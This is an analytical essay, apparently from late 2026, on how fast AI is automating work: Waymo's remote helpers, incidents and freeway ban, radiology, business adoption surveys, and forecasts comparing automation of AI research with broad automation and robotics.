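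Waymo will probably miss its target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026. The company said it was on a path to that number in its *2025 year in review* (2025). In mid-November a spokesperson still put weekly rides at "over half a million", unchanged since March, according to the forecaster FutureSearch (2026). FutureSearch adds that Waymo's weekly driverless miles had meanwhile risen by about half, to 6 million. But many of those miles bring in no fares. In California, 47.9 per cent of the miles Waymo drove in the third quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 per cent in the second, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

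It is also unclear whether a driverless taxi is yet as cheap as one with a driver. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, Hong reports. Part of that loss comes from other businesses, and part probably comes from spending on expansion, so it doesn't show what a ride costs. If a driverless ride still costs more than one with a driver, taxi driving is not yet automatable.

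Rare situations can still stop part of Waymo's service. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways until it corrects the problem, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. According to Hubbard, the company had already kept its cars off freeways for more than two months that summer.

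The ban came while Waymo's average performance was improving. Its collisions in California, counting even the slightest contact, fell from 291 in the second quarter to 201 in the third, even though it drove 18 per cent more miles. A driverless car can have a good and improving safety record and still handle one rare situation so badly that a regulator takes it off the road.

### The people behind the cars

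Waymo's cars drive themselves but send questions to remote staff when a situation is unclear. In February 2026, about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The staff give advice but do not steer the cars, and a car's software can reject the advice. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the staff work in the Philippines.

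Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, which would have taken human drivers 200,000 hours at an assumed average of 20 miles an hour. Seventy remote assistants on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, so each hour of remote assistance supports about 17 hours of driving. This leaves out the people who clean, charge, repair and retrieve the cars, but the saving of labour is still large.

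*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), based on letters to seven driverless-vehicle companies, found that all seven used remote staff and refused to disclose how often those staff intervened. California's data now partly show how often this happens at Waymo. Remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, about 4 times for every 100 rides, or 4.9 times for every 1,000 miles. If these stops are independent of one another, a car has about a 61 per cent chance of driving 100 miles without one. The service still works because the cars usually detect when they need help and can wait for it. The rate per mile did not fall between the second quarter and the third, so the need for help grew with the distance driven.

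Human help can also introduce errors. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

Driving may be a poor guide to how long other robots will take. Sexton observes that humanoids also face situations outside their training, but are lighter and slower than cars, so their mistakes are less likely to kill anyone. Companies might therefore release humanoids that are less reliable than self-driving cars. Humanoids can also use AI that didn't exist for most of Waymo's history. On the other hand, a household robot would have to do hundreds of jobs in rooms that nobody has mapped, while driving is a single job with painted lanes and written rules, and Waymo maps each city in advance.

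### Why there are still radiologists

Radiology seemed easier to automate than driving, because radiologists spend much of their day looking at digital images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, since AI would be better than them within five years. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. Yet in 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training positions, and average pay was 48 per cent higher than in 2015.

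Mousa gives several reasons why AI has not replaced radiologists. Most models look for one condition in one kind of image, so a hospital would need dozens to cover ordinary work. Models also often perform worse at hospitals whose machines or patients differ from those in the training data. Regulators set a higher standard for software that works without a doctor, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed. Interpreting images is also only part of the job. In one study, radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time on it, and the rest on work such as supervising scans, teaching, and talking to patients and other doctors.

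Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much that last point matters. If AI read every image instantly and perfectly, and nothing else changed, a radiologist who spends 36 per cent of her time on images could handle about 1.6 times as many patients. Hospitals could then manage with about a third fewer radiologists, unless doctors ordered more scans, as they have in the past when scanning became quicker and cheaper.

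AI can still remove much of the work. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) compared the usual practice of having two radiologists read each image with a system that used AI to decide which images needed only one reader. The AI system reduced the reading by 44 per cent and found at least as many cancers, though a radiologist still looked at every image.

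Radiology therefore shows that AI's success at a job's most visible task does not mean the whole job can be automated. It is weaker evidence about what AI could do now, since most of the models Mousa describes are narrow tools. A general model that could read any scan and discuss it with doctors would remove some of the technical obstacles, but it would not by itself change the law or the insurance.

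### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American firms whether they use AI in any part of their business. The share that said yes rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. At that pace, half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would be using AI by early 2031. That date is only illustrative, because new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate.

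The Census figure can understate or overstate AI's importance. It can understate it because large firms are more likely to use AI, but each firm counts equally, so a plumber who works alone has the same weight as a bank with 100,000 staff. It can overstate it because a firm counts as a user even if only one employee asks a chatbot to tidy up an email, so a rise to 100 per cent would not mean that AI had automated any jobs.

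Large companies have gone further. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. Agents may take time to pay for themselves, or companies may be using them for work that matters little to profits. Even the 37 per cent includes companies that report a very small effect, and executives who have just paid for an AI project may be inclined to believe it raised earnings.

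For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of their firms used AI, far more than in the Census survey, partly because the two surveys cover different kinds of firm. Yet more than 80 per cent reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives who used AI themselves averaged only an hour or two a week.

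The executives expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4 per cent and lowering employment by 0.7 per cent. These changes are small compared with the twofold or greater gains that staff at AI companies report for themselves. The executives answered before most of the stronger agents of 2026 existed, and their forecasts may be wrong. But the forecasts still matter, because a manager who expects a gain of 1.4 per cent has little reason to rebuild a company around AI.

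### What slows businesses down

A firm that buys an AI agent still has to connect it to the firm's systems. Suppose a wholesaler wants an agent to reorder stock. The stock records are in a 20-year-old database, the discounts are in a spreadsheet, and only one employee knows that a certain supplier never delivers in August. The agent can't order sensibly until someone gives it all three. Robots need the same kind of work. Humanoid's agreement with Schaeffler, for example, includes help fitting robots into existing production lines.

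The wholesaler also has to decide who pays if the agent orders 10,000 boxes instead of 1,000. It knows from experience how often employees make such mistakes and what to do about them. But when an agent makes one, the wholesaler, the software company and the insurer may each expect one of the others to bear the loss. Until a contract or a court settles the question, the cheapest protection is to have a person approve each large order, and the time this takes limits the savings.

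Licensing adds delays that have little to do with what the technology can do. Waymo needed approval from one California agency in August 2026 to expand into Sacramento and San Diego, and a different agency banned it from the freeways three months later. Other states have their own rules. In medicine and law, only licensed people may do certain work, so a firm can't legally give it to an AI system, even one that does it better.

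Reorganisation usually takes longest. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David describes how American factories adopted electric motors. In 1899 these motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery, and they took about two more decades to supply half. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and changed nothing else, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. They often had to wait to do this until the old building was worth replacing.

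Offices face constraints like those of the old building. Suppose ten junior staff at an accounting firm prepare tax returns and two partners check them. If AI prepares the returns in minutes, the partners still can't check them any faster, so the firm completes few extra returns. If it charges by the hour, it also earns less for each one. To benefit, the firm has to change its prices, find a quicker way to check returns and decide how to train future partners who have never prepared one.

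Better AI would shorten some of these delays more than others. An agent could write the software that connects it to the wholesaler's database, and a more reliable agent would need fewer approvals. But the accounting firm would still have to renegotiate with its clients, and a hospital would still need an insurer willing to cover a diagnosis that no doctor had reviewed.

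## Which is likely to be finished first

The argument that AI research will be fully automated first is that AI companies can freely automate their own work. But that work requires many different skills, which is the argument that broad automation will be finished first.

### The case for AI research

AI research is digital, so an agent can read the code, start an experiment and see the result without doing any physical work. Peter Bentley of University College London objects that AI can't keep improving itself unless it can also improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. His objection is a reason to doubt how far self-improvement could go, but today's AI researchers don't manufacture chips either, so AI could take over their whole job and still depend on other people for its hardware.

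A program can check many of the results of AI research, so a company can train AI on the work as well as test it. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark collects evidence of how fast AI is improving at such tasks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in the subject, but most of his evidence is public. On CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, agents train small open models further to raise the models' scores on standard tests. In April 2026 the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, about half the 51 per cent that the models' own developers achieved.

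The company that trains the AI also employs the researchers who use it. If an agent mishandles an experiment, the researcher who notices can describe the mistake to the team training the next version. The company also has records of its failed experiments and abandoned projects, which the published literature mostly lacks. Hospital records are harder for the company to get and full of private information.

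The incentive to automate AI research is strong because AI researchers are scarce and expensive. An agent that cost $500 a day to run would save money if it replaced a researcher who costs $4,000 a day, but not if it replaced a clerk who earns $200. Investors are also funding the attempt. Clark mentions a start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, that raised $500 million to automate AI research.

Failures also matter less in research than in most work. One good idea from a hundred experiments may be an excellent result for a laboratory, but a surgeon can't fail that often. Nobody needs a robot or a professional licence to do AI research, although governments could still require people to approve the most dangerous steps.

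These are good reasons to expect AI research to be automated early, but they give little reason to expect the same of its last few tasks. Clark thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas. Like Anthropic, he argues that it may not have to, because most progress comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks. But rare ideas may account for much of the progress. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer and one scaling rule explained most of the efficiency gains they could trace. An AI system that only scaled and repaired existing designs might keep research going, but much more slowly than one that could invent something as important as the transformer.

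Clark concludes that AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that it is unclear how much of AI research it will automate.

### The case for broad automation

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett argue that people overestimate how much of a researcher's job is abstract reasoning. A researcher also needs to pursue a goal without being told each step, keep a project coherent over weeks or months, operate software through its menus and windows, and coordinate with colleagues. Many ordinary jobs require the same abilities at a lower level. Erdil and Barnett conclude that by the time AI can replace a researcher completely, it will already have taken over a large share of routine work.

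Their main example is the job of a medical scientist. They took 14 tasks from O\*NET and judged that reasoning alone would be enough for only 6, such as writing grant applications. Only one of the five most important tasks was among the 6. Most of the physical obstacles disappear when each of those five is matched with something similar in AI research:

| Medical scientist's task | Is reasoning alone enough? | Rough equivalent in AI research |
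|---|---|---|
| Handle toxic materials safely | No | None |
| Evaluate the effects of drugs, parasites and so on | No | Evaluate the effects of a training method |
| Plan and direct studies of disease | No | Plan and direct experiments on models |
| Prepare and analyse tissue and cell samples | No | Prepare and analyse training data |
| Standardise doses and manufacturing procedures | Yes | Standardise a training procedure |

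Erdil and Barnett's table does not include the equivalents in the last column, and other matches are possible, but preparing a dataset does not require manual dexterity. Erdil and Barnett also had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations by whether they needed reasoning alone, complex use of a computer or physical presence. It classified much of the work as physical. That is good evidence that AI won't soon replace biologists, but the argument that it won't soon replace AI researchers has to rest on agency, long projects and coordination.

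The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues supports their point about agency. The agents in the experiment handled the engineering but failed because they didn't change course after disappointing results. If a future model learns to change course in any field, it will probably be a better project manager and policy analyst too.

However, AI may gain agency in some settings long before others. In February 2026 Epoch AI reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require seeing and operating a screen than on METR's main tasks. Both were doubling roughly twice a year, so screen-based tasks lagged by five to seven doublings, or about three years. Most AI research runs through code and text commands, whereas much office work runs through screens designed for people. AI could therefore become a competent independent researcher while it still struggled to use a company's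 invoicing software. Models have improved since February, and the gap may have narrowed.

An Epoch AI employee forecast when AI would be able to do three tasks from their own job. The employee gave AI an even chance of rebuilding an interactive website for a complicated economic model by late 2027, a task that would take a person several days. Copying a finished article to two websites is easier and takes a person about two hours, but the employee didn't expect AI to have an even chance of doing it until mid-2028. Writing the article came last, in late 2028 or early 2029, because it is hard to measure whether writing is good.

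Coordination may also be less of an obstacle in AI research than in other work. As AI agents replace researchers, the agents have fewer people to coordinate with, and they can share files and results. Whatever software estate agents use, they will still have to deal with calls and changes of mind from buyers, sellers and lawyers.

Erdil and Barnett are most convincing about the last research tasks to be automated, such as choosing a laboratory's direction, which may take the same judgement as other senior jobs. Some early evidence suggests that AI is acquiring research taste on narrower problems. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, though the tasks had answers that could be verified.

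### Able to do most jobs, or in use in them

Both sides can be right if one means what AI is able to do and the other means what it is used to do. Imagine that in 2029 an AI system can do 80 per cent of desk jobs but can't choose research projects well until a year later. Its developer then dismisses most of its researchers within months, while most other employers are still arguing about contracts and liability. In that case, AI would have been able to do most desk work before it could do AI research, but AI research would have been the first to be automated in practice.

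Erdil and Barnett's claim is about how widely AI is used as well as what it can do. They expect waves of automation to displace workers on a large scale before AI transforms science or economic growth. The evidence on use so far goes against that order. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, while about a fifth of American firms use AI for anything. If the share of firms using AI keeps growing at its recent pace, it will be a little over a third at the end of 2028. If AI research were fully automated by then, adoption would have to grow far faster for broad automation to come first in practice.

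Even the claim about ability needs care, because an AI that can do a job's tasks may still be unable to do the whole job. The Epoch AI employee expects AI to manage all three of the tested tasks by about early 2029 but doesn't expect to be replaced then. For example, once Claude can prepare good questions for a podcast, the hard part is asking the right follow-up during the conversation. The same could happen in AI research, where automating each task may reveal another that nobody had listed.

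### AI does the engineering and people direct it

AI research might also spend years almost fully automated. Kwa models this possibility in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He assumes that the automated share of research, *f*, follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

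f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀/E)^v)

Here E is the effective compute behind the best AI system, E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half the work, and *v* determines how quickly automation rises as E grows. Kwa takes 1/*v* to be between 1.5 and 4.2. If 1/*v* is 3, going from 50 to 73 per cent automation takes about 20 times as much effective compute, and going from 50 to 99 per cent takes about a million times as much.

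He starts by assuming that efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that steady rate, going from 50 to 99 per cent automation would take about 5.4 years, and going from 99 to 99.9 per cent another 2.7. The full model also includes automation speeding up research and slower growth in computing power after 2029. Its median date for reaching 99 per cent is 2032.

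AI never does 100 per cent of the work in this model, because Kwa assumes it can't, to be conservative. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI can eventually do all coding. Its curve heads towards 105 per cent, so it passes 100 at a definite level of ability, and people then have no coding left to do. Kwa calls the 105 figure somewhat arbitrary. Neither assumption comes from data on the hardest tasks, since nobody has automated them yet.

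Even without full automation, most of Kwa's simulations show research output 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. Nearly all of the consequences people associate with full automation might therefore arrive while a few researchers still choose directions and approve results. The delay in automating their work would also give the rest of the economy time to catch up. If the last 1 per cent of research took a decade to automate, AI could finish automating most office work first, as Erdil and Barnett predict, despite the long head start in research.

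The automated researcher that OpenAI plans to build would come close to fully automating AI research, but it would still need a human supervisor. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions, which would be a large step beyond the present AI research intern.

### Whether automated researchers would speed up robots

Much of robotics is AI research. Better simulators require programming and physics, and better control requires models that learn more from each example, so a company with thousands of automated researchers could assign some of them to these problems at once. If teaching a robot to fold shirts takes 3,300 hours of human demonstrations, a learning method 100 times as efficient would cut that to 33 hours. Robots might then need only a week to learn a new task that now requires a large recording project.

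Automated researchers would help less with testing. Suppose a company wants to be 95 per cent confident that its household robot causes a serious accident less than once in 10,000 hours. It would need about 30,000 hours of operation without a serious accident. A thousand robots could do that in 30 hours of running time, but somebody has to build them and find enough different homes to test them in. If engineers then change the robot's hand, they may have to repeat the test. Finding out whether a gearbox lasts five years takes even longer, although engineers can learn something by running it hard for a few months.

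Factories would take years to expand as well. AgiBot's figures imply that the industry shipped about 22,500 humanoids in the first half of 2026, a rate of 45,000 a year. Annual production would reach 10 million in about five years if it tripled every year, or in nearly eight if it doubled. Robots could eventually help build more robot factories faster, but existing factories have to make the first of those robots.

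Clark similarly expects that as digital work speeds up across the economy, the slow steps will be those that involve the physical world, such as drug trials. Erdil and Barnett think that even after AI takes over research, most of the acceleration in science will come from automating other work, including building the infrastructure that experiments need.

Automating AI research first would thus make general robotics arrive sooner, by years if software is the main obstacle. Robots would speed up AI research less, because they would help mainly by building chips and data centres.

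### What the forecasts are about

Many of the published forecasts that seem to disagree about when AI will automate research concern different milestones. Clark sees at least a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. He gives 30 per cent by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. The forecaster at Redwood Research put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30 per cent, about half of Clark's figure for a similar milestone.

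The AI Futures Project has forecast a milestone called the Automated Coder, which is easier to reach than full automation of AI research. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. People at that company could still choose every experiment. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median forecast for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

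In one of the group's methods, the date is sensitive to the assumed doubling time. In August Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the speedup minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The speedup minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the milestone would arrive around November 2027.

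METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the group's forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human researchers in the world. It resembles Cotra's parity, and people could still contribute after it. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

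They infer from METR's report that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 per cent. They then extrapolated in several ways. Recent gains in research taste point to the second half of 2027, Anthropic's index of automation levels to late 2027, and its staff's own estimates of their productivity to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027.

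The agreement between these methods counts for less because they draw heavily on evidence from one company. Claude graded the automation levels, the staff may overestimate their productivity, and METR considers its own figure very uncertain. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned METR's report, which came out shortly before the company's planned stock-market launch at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. These are reasons to want independent confirmation, though they don't show that METR was wrong. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR considered other explanations for the acceleration, and thought that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it had lasted.

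In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent. He thinks some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what AI companies had already said.

The group has revised its forecasts before. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60 per cent. Three months later, he thought the harder milestone would probably arrive in 2027. Large revisions are reasonable after surprising evidence, but they suggest that new surprises could also change the dates by a lot.

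The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, gives a much later forecast. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, said 2047.

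| Forecaster | Milestone | Role left for people | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Supervision | March 2028 (a target) |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Most research decisions | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Clark | AI that could build its own successor | None required | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | None required, but people might help | Probably 2027 |
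| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to do all white-collar work | Physical work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| METR | 99% of AI research automated | The last 1% | 2032 (model's median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI that outperforms professionals in non-physical occupations | Physical work and some remaining tasks | 2050, if before 2100 (experts' median) |

Different definitions explain why an Automated Coder might arrive years before AI that can do every desk job, but not why Lifland and colleagues' forecasts differ from those of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, since the two groups' milestones are similar. The experts gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 assuming it arrives this century, which falls to about 20 per cent after allowing for the chance that it doesn't. The institute's condition that most of the panel must agree could add some delay, but hardly a decade.

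The experts answered before METR's report, and one of their shorter-term forecasts already seems to underestimate progress. Their median prediction for the longest 80 per cent time horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This doesn't prove their date for AGI is also too late, because software tasks with clear answers may keep getting easier for AI while many other professions remain hard to automate.

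Forecasts of AGI that include physical skills are even less useful for predicting when research will be automated. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that a definition on the forecasting site Metaculus requires robotics, so AI might do remote work or scientific research long before meeting it. The definition also leaves out long-term agency and new scientific insight, so a system could meet it without being able to automate research.

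Forecasts are most useful for judging the order when the same people date both milestones. Lifland and colleagues expect the automated AI researcher first, but think AI that can do all white-collar work could follow within months. If they are right, AI will be able to do AI research only shortly before it can do other desk work, while robots and adoption by businesses will lag further behind.
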